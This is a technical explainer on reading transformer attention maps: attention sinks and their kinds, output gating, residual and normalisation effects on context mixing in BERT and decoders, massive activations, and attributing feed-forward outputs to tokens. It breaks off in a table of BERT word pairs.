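An attention map misleads most when a head puts nearly all of its weight on a token that supplies almost nothing. This is common in large language models, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that in Llama-3.1-8B the first token of a text receives 71% of the attention on average, but its contribution weights make up only 14% of what a layer adds to the residual stream. A sink appears on the map as a bright vertical stripe because almost every position attends to the same token.

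Sinks also distort summary statistics of an attention map. In the same model, including the first token lowers the average entropy of a head's attention from 2.61 to 1.21, so the head looks far more selective than it is among the remaining tokens.

### Why a head can't decline to read

The softmax makes every row of the map add up to 1, whether or not the text contains anything relevant to the head. If three tokens all score −3, each gets a weight of one third, just as if all three had scored 3, because only the differences between scores matter. The head then writes the average of three value vectors that may have nothing to do with its usual function.

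A head can write nothing in two ways. Its value vectors can cancel, which requires the right balance of weights in every text, or it can put its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, prove a lower bound for the weight that the second way requires. Suppose that one token's value vector has a length of at most c₀, and that all the others reach at least c₁ along some common direction, so they can't cancel. If the output is no longer than δ, the weight on the short vector must be at least

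(c₁ − δ) / (c₀ + c₁)

With c₀ = 0.1, c₁ = 1 and δ = 0.1, that is 0.82. A head of this kind whose output is close to zero must therefore put high attention weight on the sink, which appears as a bright stripe in the attention map.

This is called the no-op account, after the computer instruction that does nothing. It matches what Clark and colleagues suggested about BERT's separators, which have short value vectors. Su, Zhang and colleagues note in *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, that the sink token changes with depth. BERT's early heads often attend to the classification token, its middle heads to separators, and its late heads to punctuation such as full stops.

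### The first token in language models

In decoder models, the usual sink is the first token. Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in 2023. They found that a model restricted to a sliding window of recent tokens performs well only if it also keeps the sink tokens, as Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues recount in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025).

Barbero and colleagues measured what share of heads in three Llama 3.1 models gives the first token more than 80% of their attention on average. It was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion. The 78% is a share of heads, although their introduction describes it as a share of attention. It implies that at least 63% of all attention in that model goes to the first token. Small models can have much weaker sinks. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that the first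 position gets only 6% of the attention in a model with 124 million parameters.

Unlike every other position in a decoder, the first can attend only to itself, so its vector never mixes with those of other tokens. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) tested whether this contributes to attention sinks by forcing position 16 in Llama-2-7B to attend only to itself. The share of heads giving that position more than 0.3 of their attention rose from under 1% to 84%. The share giving the first token more than 0.5 fell from 88% to 54%, so the new sink drew weight away from the old one.

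According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token, which acts as the sink, has a very long vector in the residual stream but unusually short keys and values. Its attention score is still high because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

The value vectors of sink tokens are short, but not zero. In the model with 124 million parameters, the first token's value vector is 0.42 times as long as those of later tokens. *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured 10,000 sink tokens and 10,000 ordinary ones in each of two diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked positions over many passes. The average length was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for ordinary tokens in LLaDA (a ratio of 0.31), and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream (0.40). These are lengths before multiplication by the output matrix, which could change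 the ratios. If a sink with a relative length of 0.35 has 70% of the weight, its weighted vector has a length of about 0.25. The other tokens, which share the remaining 30%, can together reach at most 0.3, and only if their vectors all point the same way.

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that uses its sink as a default. The head attends sharply to an apostrophe when that is the previous token, and otherwise attends to the special token that begins every text. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the beginning token has the shortest, so the head writes a lot to the residual stream after an apostrophe and little otherwise.

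They also suggest why training produces so many idle heads. Each attention layer mixes information between positions, and too much mixing over many layers could make the vectors at different positions hard to tell apart. Sinks would slow the mixing. When they replaced "greatest" with "best" in a text for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the other positions if they had removed the beginning token. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters, and sinks were almost absent in those trained on texts of 128 tokens but became more common as the training texts grew longer.

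Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. They trained a model with the same special token always in first position, then removed that token. The share of heads with a sink (at a threshold of 0.3) fell from 91% to almost zero, and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. The model clearly depends on the token, but it had never seen a text without it, so the higher loss may not come from excess mixing. A model trained without a fixed first token formed a weaker sink on whatever token came first, in 65% of its heads, and reached the same loss of about 2.7.

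### Active suppression

Cunningham and Muça Cirone dispute the idea that sinks are passive. They found that the first token's projected value vector has a cosine similarity of about −0.2 with those of later tokens, whose vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with one another. If a head gives small weights to many tokens, its output would therefore drift in the direction these tokens share, and in their account the sink cancels this drift.

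They describe the effect with a simple formula. Let α be the weight on the sink and s the length of its projected value vector. The other tokens share the remaining weight, 1 − α, and κ is the length of the weighted average of their vectors. Let γ be the dot product of the sink's vector with that average. The squared length of the head's output is then

‖o‖² = α²s² + 2α(1 − α)γ + (1 − α)²κ²

With s = 0.3 and κ = 1, three values of γ give these output lengths:

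| Weight on the sink | γ = −0.1 | γ = 0 | γ = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the first column, the vectors oppose each other and the output is shortest at

α = (κ² − γ) / (κ² − 2γ + s²) = 1.1 / 1.29 ≈ 0.85

Moving the last 15% of the weight to the sink would make the output vector longer. Cunningham and Muça Cirone observed a head in Llama-3.1-8B whose output is likewise shortest when some weight remains on other tokens. They present this as evidence against the view that a head's output is smallest when all the weight is on the sink.

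But the minimum doesn't require opposition. At α = 1, the slope of the squared length is 2(s² − γ), so the output is shortest at an α below 1 whenever γ is smaller than s². This holds for vectors at right angles, as the second column shows, and for vectors with a small positive cosine. Opposition lowers the minimum from 0.29 to 0.25 and moves it further from α = 1. The evidence for opposition is the negative cosine, not the shape of the curve.

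The formula also treats κ and γ as constants, although the average of the other vectors differs between readers. Cunningham and Muça Cirone checked this by fitting straight lines and found median R² values above 0.8 and 0.7 in most layers. Part of that fit is automatic, because both fitted quantities contain the factor 1 − α and so must reach zero when the sink has all the weight.

To test whether the sink's vector matters, they shrank it towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of the 8-billion-parameter model. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector got shorter. This is good evidence that first-token sinks affect the model's output, but weaker evidence that they work by opposing other tokens, because a model trained with a nearly constant vector in many of its heads would probably perform worse without it, whatever the vector's direction. Rotating the vector without changing its length would distinguish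 between the two explanations.

They also looked at heads that write very little. After they set the sink's vector to zero, these heads' outputs fell inside a cone that is centered on the later tokens' average direction and contains 90% of those tokens' value vectors. They interpreted this as semantic drift that the sink normally prevents. But this result is almost inevitable, because without the sink the output is a positively weighted sum of those vectors. It shows that the sink changes the output's direction, but not that this helps the model.

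### Broadcast sinks

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that two sinks can look alike on an attention map but have opposite effects. A no-op sink has a value vector near zero, so attending to it suppresses the head's output. A broadcast sink has a value vector of normal length, so the head adds much the same vector at every position that attends to it.

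They first trained small models on tasks that require one behaviour or the other. In one task, a single head had to output zero for some tokens and copy the rest, and it learned a sink with a value vector near zero. In the other, a two-layer model had to add a rotated copy of one token to every position. It learned to attend to that token from every position, and the token's value vector was about as long as the others.

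The second model's attention output was also close to rank one, meaning that the vectors it added at different positions were nearly multiples of a single vector. This happens in any head where one vector of ordinary length dominates. The output of a no-op head may not be close to rank one, because most of its small output may come from the remaining attention weights on other tokens.

Fesser and colleagues then examined DINOv2, a vision transformer, which treats image patches as tokens. Its sinks fell into two groups. One, mainly in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than 0.2 times the usual length. The other, mainly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and outputs close to rank one.

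Interventions supported the division between no-op and broadcast sinks. Setting a no-op sink's value to zero changed the final vectors little, but giving it an ordinary token's value, or blocking attention to it, changed them much more. Zeroing a broadcast sink's value had a large effect. Replacing it with the sink's value from another image had a much smaller effect, so most of what these sinks broadcast did not depend on the image, and they seem to act more like a learned constant.

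These results come from vision models and small artificial tasks, so they don't show how common broadcast sinks are in language models. Indirect evidence suggests that some language-model sinks are active. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz trained a classifier to recognise false answers from the attention each token receives. Although its input contained only attention weights, the classifier relied mainly on sinks with long value vectors. The strongest sink was nearly always in the prompt, but weaker ones often appeared in the generated answer. Binkowski and colleagues caution that this association does not show that sinks cause false answers.

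The three accounts may each be correct for different heads. The perplexity test in Llama changed the first token's vector in every head of 29 layers at once, so its result doesn't show which heads have an empty sink and which have an active one.

### Models that don't need a sink

If heads use sinks because they can't stay silent in any other way, a model with another way to stay silent should not form them. One option is to add 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

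α_ij = exp(s_ij) / (1 + Σ_m exp(s_im))

This has the same effect as an extra token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. Three tokens with scores of −3 now get weights of 0.04 each, and the remaining 0.87 adds nothing to the output. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* gave its small model a similar place to put unused weight. The first position's share of the attention fell from 6.0% to 0.5%, and the relative length of its value vector rose from 0.42 to 0.99. The first token's short value vector therefore seems to develop in training because the token serves as a sink, rather than being a fixed property of the position.

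Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, instead used the output gate described earlier, which multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1. They compared several versions in models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token:

| Gate | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
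| On each entry of a head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| On each head's output as a whole | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| On the output, the same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The sink nearly disappears only if the gate can close, depends on the reading position and differs between heads. Such a gate can turn off one head at one reading position, which is what the sink does according to the no-op account. A gate on the value vectors can't do this, because it depends on the token being read and affects every reading position equally. However, *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) considers it still unclear how gating suppresses sinks.

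Most of gating's improvement in perplexity does not depend on removing the sink. Gating the value vectors achieved 78% of the best version's gain while the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the nonlinearity that a gate adds between the value and output matrices. On the long-text benchmark RULER, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ungated model 79.5 at 32,000 tokens, the longest text length used in their training. After an adjustment to the position encoding extended both to 128,000 tokens, they scored 58.8 and 31.7. Sinks may therefore do little harm at lengths seen in training but adapt badly to longer ones, though Qiu and colleagues offer no rigorous explanation.

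Gates do not always help. When Zhang and colleagues converted a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters into a diffusion model, adding gates made it worse on seven of eight benchmarks. Adding a dedicated sink token, which attends only to itself, improved it on six. The model had already learned to work without gates, so this result does not contradict those of Qiu and colleagues, who trained with gates from the start.

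Removing one kind of sink can also lead to more of another. In a vision transformer that Fesser and colleagues trained, gating reduced no-op sinks from 0.25 per image to zero but raised broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. Qiu and colleagues measured only attention to the first token, so their measurement would miss broadcast sinks at other positions.

A gated model's attention map looks cleaner, but it isn't necessarily a better guide to what the head writes. In the best version, the average gate value was 0.116, so a row may show a weight of 0.8 on a noun while the gate removes almost everything the head read from it. In a model without gates, the bright stripe is at least a sign that the head may be doing little.

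### Identifying a sink from its value vectors

To find out which kind of sink a map shows, one can compare the sink's projected value vector with those of other tokens in the same head. In a gated model, the comparison must also include the gate.

| Kind of sink | Length relative to other tokens | Direction | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | Near zero | Unimportant | Very short |
| Suppressing | Short, but not negligible | Against the average of the others | Shorter than the other tokens alone would give |
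| Broadcast | About normal | Any | Nearly the same direction for all readers |

The 0.2 limit that separated no-op sinks in DINOv2 may not suit other models. The language-model sinks measured so far have 0.3 to 0.4 times the usual length, which puts them between the first and last rows, so their direction matters.

Contribution weights within a single head can't identify an idle sink. In the suppression example, the output is shortest when the sink's attention weight is 0.85, and its contribution weight is then also 0.85. The two weights are always equal where the output is shortest, because the sink's vector and the average of the others then have equal projections onto the output. The sink therefore supplies most of a very small output. Measuring contributions against the whole layer's output avoids this problem, and so does checking the length of the head's output.

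When the geometry is ambiguous, replacing the sink's value vector is a better test of what the sink contributes. If setting the vector to zero changes nothing, the sink is a no-op. If zeroing it changes the result but substituting the same head's sink value vector from another text does not, the head is adding a constant. The sink carries something specific to the text only if that substitution also changes the result.

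## Residual connections and normalisation: how much of a token is kept

The model adds the attention output to the vector already at the reading position, so that vector hardly changes when a head puts nearly all of its weight on an empty sink. How much the vector changes depends on both its original length and the heads' output, and an attention map shows neither.

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extended norm-based analysis from the attention output to the whole attention block. In BERT, this block consists of the attention layer, the residual connection around it and the layer normalisation that follows.

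### Splitting the attention block

In a post-norm model such as BERT, this vector enters the normalisation at position i:

y_i = x_i + Σ_j p_ij, with p_ij = Σ_h α_ij^h f^h(x_j)

Here p_ij is everything that position j supplies through all heads, and x_i is the residual term. Layer normalisation, with its learned scale γ and shift β, then acts on this sum. One can subtract the mean from each term separately, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. As in direct logit attribution, one holds the standard deviation at its value in the run and divides every term by it. Define

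g(v) = γ (v − μ(v)) / σ(y_i)

where σ(y_i) always comes from the whole sum, whichever term v is. The output of the block is then

LN(y_i) = Σ_{j≠i} g(p_ij) + g(p_ii) + g(x_i) + β

plus a constant if the layer has an output bias. This involves no approximation. The sum over j ≠ i is the context that the position takes from elsewhere. The terms g(p_ii) and g(x_i) preserve its own content, which travels partly through attention to itself and partly through the residual connection.

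The context-mixing ratio compares the lengths of these two parts:

ρ_i = ‖Σ_{j≠i} g(p_ij)‖ / (‖Σ_{j≠i} g(p_ij)‖ + ‖g(p_ii) + g(x_i)‖)

Every term contains the same σ(y_i), so it cancels in the ratio. Normalisation can change the ratio only by subtracting means and by scaling some entries more than others through γ.

In the running example, position 3 reads from positions 1, 2 and 3 with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The weights therefore put 90% on other positions. Suppose that the old vector at position 3 is (3, 1). Positions 1 and 2 add (0, 0.07) and (0.6, 0.2), which sum to (0.6, 0.27), with a length of 0.66. Position 3 adds (−0.4, 0.1) through attention, and with the old vector this makes (2.6, 1.1), with a length of 2.82. Ignoring normalisation, the context-mixing ratio is

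0.66 / (0.66 + 2.82) ≈ 19%

(The example can't include layer normalisation, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns almost any vector with two entries into (1, −1) or (−1, 1).)

An alternative is to assume that attention and the residual connection each supply half of the result, as Abnar and Zuidema did in 2020 for attention rollout, a method for tracing attention across layers. In the example, this gives 45%, more than twice the measured share.

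### Mixing in BERT and RoBERTa

Kobayashi and colleagues computed the ratio on the same 992 Wikipedia passages they used in their 2020 study. They replaced about 12% of the tokens with a mask token, as in BERT's training. The table gives the average over tokens and layers, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Basis of the ratio | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% (45.0–100.0) | 95.8% (3.8–100.0) |
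| Norms, attention only | 85.2% (4.9–100.0) | 84.4% (13.8–100.0) |
| Weights, with an assumed equal split | 48.6% (22.5–50.0) | 47.9% (1.9–50.0) |
| Norms, with the measured residual | 22.3% (2.0–65.7) | 19.6% (1.8–69.9) |
| Norms, with residual and normalisation | 18.8% (1.3–61.3) | 16.2% (1.5–73.4) |

The largest correction comes from the residual connection. The equal split overstates mixing on average, but because it caps mixing at 50%, it understates mixing for tokens that take most of their new vector from context.

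The result for BERT-base is stable. Across 25 versions trained from different random seeds, the average was 17.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. It was between 18.3% and 18.6% on film reviews, news and a mixed collection of texts, although these texts are much shorter than the Wikipedia passages.

Among BERT models, the ratio tends to fall as the number of layers grows, from 37.3% with two layers to about 27% with four, just under 19% with eight or twelve, and 14.9% with 24. A model with fewer layers has fewer opportunities to mix, so it may have to mix more in each layer. But in RoBERTa the ratio rises from 16.2% with 12 layers to 19.7% with 24, so depth can't be the only cause.

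In the middle and later layers of BERT-base, masked tokens had a higher ratio (19–30%) than tokens overall (15–20%). This fits the training task, in which BERT can predict a hidden word only from its context but can simply copy most visible words. The contrast is less clear in measures that leave out the residual connection.

Word frequency also matters, though less consistently. In BERT-base, the rank correlation between a word's frequency rank (1 for the most common) and its mixing ratio was −0.54, so common words take in more context than rare words, which keep more of their own content. With attention weights alone, the correlation was 0.16. The average over the 25 retrained models was weaker, at −0.36. The correlation was −0.71 in BERT-large, almost zero in the 8-layer model and positive in the three smallest. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that only models with enough capacity learn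 to discount common words. Size is a plausible explanation, but the variation between retrained models of the same size suggests that chance in training also affects the result.

### Why attention adds so little

A ratio of 22.3% means the context vector is about 0.29 times as long as the preserved part. To explain this, Kobayashi and colleagues estimated how much a layer's value and output matrices stretch a random vector when all heads attend alike. The average factor was 0.88 in BERT-base and 0.80 in BERT-large, but 1.86 in the two-layer model, which also mixes the most.

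The low ratio must be due mostly to something other than the matrices. An attention output 0.88 times as long as the old vector would still make up about 47% of the total. RoBERTa-base has a factor of 1.30, so its matrices lengthen a random vector, yet its ratio is lower than BERT-base's. To explain this, Kobayashi and colleagues point to the earlier finding that large weights often fall on short vectors. Averaging also contributes, because a weighted average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves.

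Normalisation lowers BERT-base's ratio by another 3.5 points. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute this to γ, which seems to shrink the entries where attention writes by more than it shrinks those that hold the old vector. Normalisation changes RoBERTa-large's ratio by only 0.1 points.

### Removing one term rescales the others

The decomposition divides up one output exactly, but it does not predict what the output would be if one term were removed. Removing a term changes the vector that enters the normalisation, which changes the number by which the model divides the remaining terms.

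The effect can be large, as the running example shows with RMS normalisation. This simpler method, which most current language models use, leaves out the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries:

RMSNorm(v) = γ v / RMS(v)

Before normalisation, position 3 holds (3.2, 1.37). Dividing by the root mean square, 2.46, gives (1.30, 0.56) if γ is 1. Position 2's share of this is (0.24, 0.08), with a length of 0.26, and position 1's share has a length of 0.03.

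| Position removed | Length of its term | Actual change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.257 | 0.026 |

Removing either position changes the normalised output by the same amount, although one term is nine times as long as the other. Position 2 adds (0.6, 0.2), which points in exactly the same direction as the old vector, (3, 1). It mainly makes the sum longer, and normalisation removes differences in length. Position 1 adds a short vector that turns the sum slightly, and this change survives. (Both removals leave the attention weights as they were.)

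### Decoder models

The decomposition is simpler in pre-norm decoders, which include most current language models, because they never normalise the residual stream r_i itself. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) derives it for Llama and Qwen models, where the stream after the attention layer is

r_i + Σ_j Σ_h α_ij^h RMSNorm(r_j) W_V^h W_O^h

The model divides each vector by its root mean square before computing attention, but adds the attention output to the unnormalised vector r_i. Doubling every vector in the stream would therefore leave the attention map and the attention output unchanged, but halve the output's length relative to the stream.

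Gemma 2 also normalises the attention output before adding it to the residual stream. The length of the added vector then depends mainly on a learned scale, and the value vectors determine only its direction and how much each source token contributes to it.

In pre-norm models, the residual stream gets longer with depth. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), its average norm grew over the five layers examined by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in a Pythia model and 8.8 in a Llama model. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains why some growth is expected. If each of L layers adds an independent random vector of length 1, the squared lengths add up, so the stream has a length of about √L, or 5.7 after 32 layers. If the next layer also added a vector of length 1, all of it from other positions, the context-mixing ratio would be only 1 /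 (1 + 5.7), or 15%, even though every layer had added the same amount.

Real models can compensate for the growing stream by writing longer vectors in later layers, but Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that Llama 3.1 70B does so only in part. They ran the model on ten mathematical word problems and compared the length of each layer's output with that of the stream it is added to. The relative length was fairly constant in the first half of the model, fell sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. They suggest that weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, makes it harder for the outputs of late layers to grow with the stream. Their measure resembles the context-mixing ratio, except that the attention output includes what a position reads from itself.

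Researchers disagree on whether this growth is a defect. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) adds each update at right angles to the stream, which made the stream about 120 times shorter in one configuration. *LayerRoPE* (2026) argues that the growth is useful. Across 16 pretrained models, the learned scales of the normalisation layers grow with depth and change direction in a regular way, so they could give each layer information about its depth. A model built on this idea reached a lower loss than the alternatives tested, even though its stream had 4 to 100 times the usual variance.

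### Does a small share mean a small effect?

Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the low mixing ratio may explain why other researchers could remove or replace many heads' attention patterns in BERT with little loss of accuracy. This is possible, but it doesn't follow from the ratio. A head with uniform attention weights still adds context to the residual stream, so these experiments may only show that the exact pattern matters little.

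A small addition matters if it supplies something that the old vector lacks. In the task with "Mary" and "John", the model predicts the name at the word "to", so the right name can reach that position only through attention, even if the vector that carries it is short. In the running example, suppose a later component reads the stream along the direction (−1, 3). The dot product with the old vector, (3, 1), is 0, so everything the component receives, 0.91, comes from the attention layer. Position 1 contributes 0.21 of that, although it adds the shortest vector.

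Csordás and colleagues tested the importance of layers by skipping them one at a time. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half, where additions are relatively short, changed the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping one in the first half. But it had little effect on what subsequent layers computed, and much less effect on the prediction of later tokens. They conclude that the late layers independently refine the current prediction, whereas the early ones also prepare information for use elsewhere. This difference could not have been inferred from the lengths alone. Skipping a layer also removes its feed-forward part, so the experiment doesn't isolate attention.

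Norms also don't measure direction, so a layer that erases a feature could have the same mixing ratio as one that strengthens it. In the same model, layer outputs in much of the first half pointed partly against the residual stream, which suggests they were removing earlier content. From the middle onwards, they pointed partly along it.

Similar warnings apply to the common observation that the stream barely changes from one layer to the next. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) calculated how similar the stream would be at different depths if every layer wrote something unrelated to the others. On a standard similarity scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the stream after layer i and after a later layer j would be i/j. For layers 31 and 32, that is 0.97, even though neither layer would be repeating the other.

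They condensed such similarities into one number, the effective depth, which ranges from 1, if all layers have the same representation, to the number of layers, if all the representations are unrelated. Even if the layers' additions are completely unrelated, the effective depth stays below 2, however many layers the model has. In fifteen of the sixteen decoders they tested, it was 21% to 44% lower than it would be with unrelated additions. They attribute the gap largely to similarities between the layers' additions, and warn against reading it as evidence that models leave their depth unused.

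### Massive activations

Exceptionally large values in a few of the stream's dimensions, which researchers call massive activations, can also make a norm large. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest entry in Qwen2.5-1.5B is around 8,000, while the largest in Llama-3-8B is 30 to 40. In models with massive activations in their middle layers, one or two directions account for 50% to 90% of the variance between vectors there.

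In decoders, massive activations often occur at the first token. Gahtan and colleagues recorded the highest ratio between the norm at the first position and the norm elsewhere:

| Models | Highest ratio |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 310 |
| Mistral-7B | 203 |
| Pythia, five sizes | 10–42 |
| Gemma-3-12b | 11 |
| Qwen3.5, five sizes | 3.4–5.7 |
| OLMo-2, three sizes | 1.5–2.7 |

The value for Llama-3.1-8B is hard to reconcile with a largest entry of 40 in its close relative, unless that figure excludes the first token. The ratio also depends on the layer. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) gives a ratio of only about 14 for Mistral-7B in the middle of a text, while the peak of 203 occurs at layer 2. Much of the difference is probably due to the norm growing at other positions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the norm at the first position jumps from 20 to 594 within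 the first few layers and then stays there, so the norms at other positions can partly catch up.

In a decoder, the first token can't attend to other positions, so its mixing ratio is always 0 and causes no problem. But its norm can distort averages. If 99 tokens have a norm of 1 and the first has a norm of 310, the average norm is about 4, which isn't typical of any token.

At other positions, a single large entry in the stream can make attention's contribution look small. Take a stream with 4,096 entries, all equal to 1, and a context vector whose entries are all 0.25. Their Euclidean lengths are 64 and 16, so the context-mixing ratio is 20%. If one entry of the stream rises to 1,000, the stream's length becomes 1,002 and the ratio drops to 1.6%, although context still makes up 20% of each of the other 4,095 entries. With the Manhattan length, which Ferrando and colleagues prefer, the ratio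 falls only to 16.7%.

The large entry affects what the next layer reads because it changes the vector's direction as well as its length. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) argues that, in a pre-norm model, one entry can grow very large without changing the next block's computation much, since the computation depends mainly on the stream's direction. This is right if the whole vector grows in proportion, but not if a single entry grows. In the example, normalisation divides everything by about 15.7, so each ordinary entry reaches the next layer at 6% of its former size unless γ makes up for it. Old content and new context shrink equally, so their proportions stay the same, but the context-mixing ratio makes it look as if only the context has become negligible.

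Leaving the large entries out of the norm is therefore reasonable when comparing contributions in the other dimensions, but the model may still need them. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced these entries to one feed-forward layer, which produces them when one entry of its input passes a certain size. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tried to make them unnecessary by giving small models a separate, protected part of the stream for making predictions, but training still produced a massive activation at the first token. The paper takes this as evidence that they have a function. The result does show that training produces them reliably, but this could also happen if they were a persistent side effect.

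Treating large entries differently can even reverse a result. In the study by Gahtan and colleagues, Gemma-3-12b was the only model whose effective depth did not fall below the reference value, exceeding it by 17%. When they scaled every token's vector to the same length before averaging over each text, the model's effective depth was 34% below the reference value.

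## Feed-forward layers: how context is reweighted after attention

A feed-forward network processes each position separately, but it receives a vector that already mixes several tokens. It can therefore amplify one token's contribution and erase another's after the model has computed the attention weights.

### The input to a neuron

Each neuron in the feed-forward network takes the dot product of the incoming vector with a learned vector w (a column of W_1), adds a bias, and applies an activation function g. The network multiplies the neuron's output vector, a row of W_2, by the result and adds it to the layer's output. For g, the original transformer uses ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and BERT and GPT-2 use a smoother function called GELU.

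The decomposition in the previous section splits the incoming vector at position i into one share per token, m_ij, plus a constant. The neuron's input is therefore also a sum:

s = Σ_j s_j + b, with s_j = m_ij w

where b collects the bias and the constant. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) estimates terms of this kind for neurons in a model's first layer. It combines six heads that average over similar windows of tokens, and uses their output-value circuits to find neurons that respond to the wider context.

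Context can supply much of a neuron's input. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measures the share of variation in a unit's input that comes from the token at its own position rather than from the context. In the second layer of a 12-layer GELU model, this share was 0.54 lower for feed-forward neurons, which read the residual stream after attention has written to it, than for attention units, which read it before.

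*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) tried to predict at which positions GPT-2 Medium needs the nonlinear part of its feed-forward layers. A predictor that used only the token's embedding scored 0.567, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A second predictor, which used only what the layers had added to the embedding, did as well as one that used the whole vector. But those additions include the outputs of earlier feed-forward layers, so they do not come entirely from other tokens.

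### Splitting the activation function

The activation function prevents a neuron's output from being simply split into contributions from each token. If two tokens contribute 3 and −2 to a neuron's input, the total is 1, and ReLU outputs 1. Applying ReLU to each contribution separately gives 3 and 0, which sum to 3.

In their 2023 paper on feed-forward blocks, Kobayashi and colleagues solve this with integrated gradients, a general method for dividing a function's output among its inputs. It starts from a baseline, here zero for every token, and raises all inputs together to their actual values. A token's credit is its input multiplied by the average slope of the output along the way:

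credit_j = s_j ∫₀¹ g′(ts) dt

The credits of all tokens and the bias add up to the neuron's output minus its output at the baseline. ReLU and GELU both output zero at a baseline of zero, so the credits add up to the neuron's full output.

Kobayashi and colleagues compute the integral numerically, but it has an exact solution. The slope depends only on the sum, so it is the same for every token, and its average between 0 and s is g(s)/s. Hence

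credit_j = s_j × g(s) / s

(At s = 0 the ratio is g′(0).) The method multiplies every token's input by the same number, the neuron's output divided by its input. With ReLU and no bias:

| Inputs | Sum | Output | Ratio | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 and −2 |
| 3 and −4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

GELU's ratio falls more gradually, from 0.84 for a sum of 1 to 0.16 for a sum of −1. The bias counts as one more input and can determine the outcome. Adding a bias of 2 to the second pair raises its sum to 1, which returns the tokens' credits to 3 and −4.

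*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) uses the same ratio and describes it as the slope of a line through zero. Kobayashi and colleagues call that method a coarse approximation and their own exact, but the two give identical numbers at this step.

Because each neuron applies one ratio to all tokens, it can't change their proportions within its own input. The reweighting comes from differences between neurons. Let r_i be the list of ratios at position i. Token j then contributes

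m_ij W_1 diag(r_i) W_2

to the network's output. For one position in one text, the network therefore acts as a single matrix on every token's share. The expression has the same form as the one for a gated attention head.

In a hypothetical network with two ReLU neurons, token A supplies inputs of 1 and −3, and token B supplies 1 and 1. The inputs sum to 2 for the first neuron and −2 for the second, so the first is active and the second outputs zero. A's input vector has a length of 3.16 and B's has a length of 1.41, but both tokens contribute 1 to the first neuron's output and nothing to the second's.

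### Maps before and after the network

To measure this reweighting in trained models, Kobayashi and colleagues draw a new map after each component, in which each cell shows the length of token j's contribution to position i. They compare two maps of the same text by the rank correlation ρ between their cells and report 1 − ρ, which is 0 if the order of the cells stays the same and 1 if the two orders are unrelated.

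They tested eleven versions of BERT and RoBERTa, as well as GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and OPT with 125 million. On the 992 Wikipedia passages from their earlier studies, the feed-forward network changed the map by 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2, averaged over layers. Normalisation changed it more, by 0.27 in BERT-base and 0.38 in GPT-2. In BERT-base, the feed-forward network had the largest effect in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11, while normalisation had the largest effect in layers 10 and 11. In GPT-2, the feed-forward networks in the early layers had the largest effect.

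These averages do not show whether a position's main sources changed. A passage of 122 tokens has nearly 15,000 cells, most of them probably small, and the rank correlation gives changes in order among negligible contributions as much weight as changes among large ones.

The word pairs are more informative. Kobayashi and colleagues subtracted the map before the network from the map after it, and looked for the pairs with the largest average increase. These are some of the pairs near the top:

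| Model and layer | Contribution from | To |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 1 | "soap" | "opera" |
| BERT-base, 6 | "behalf" | "on" |
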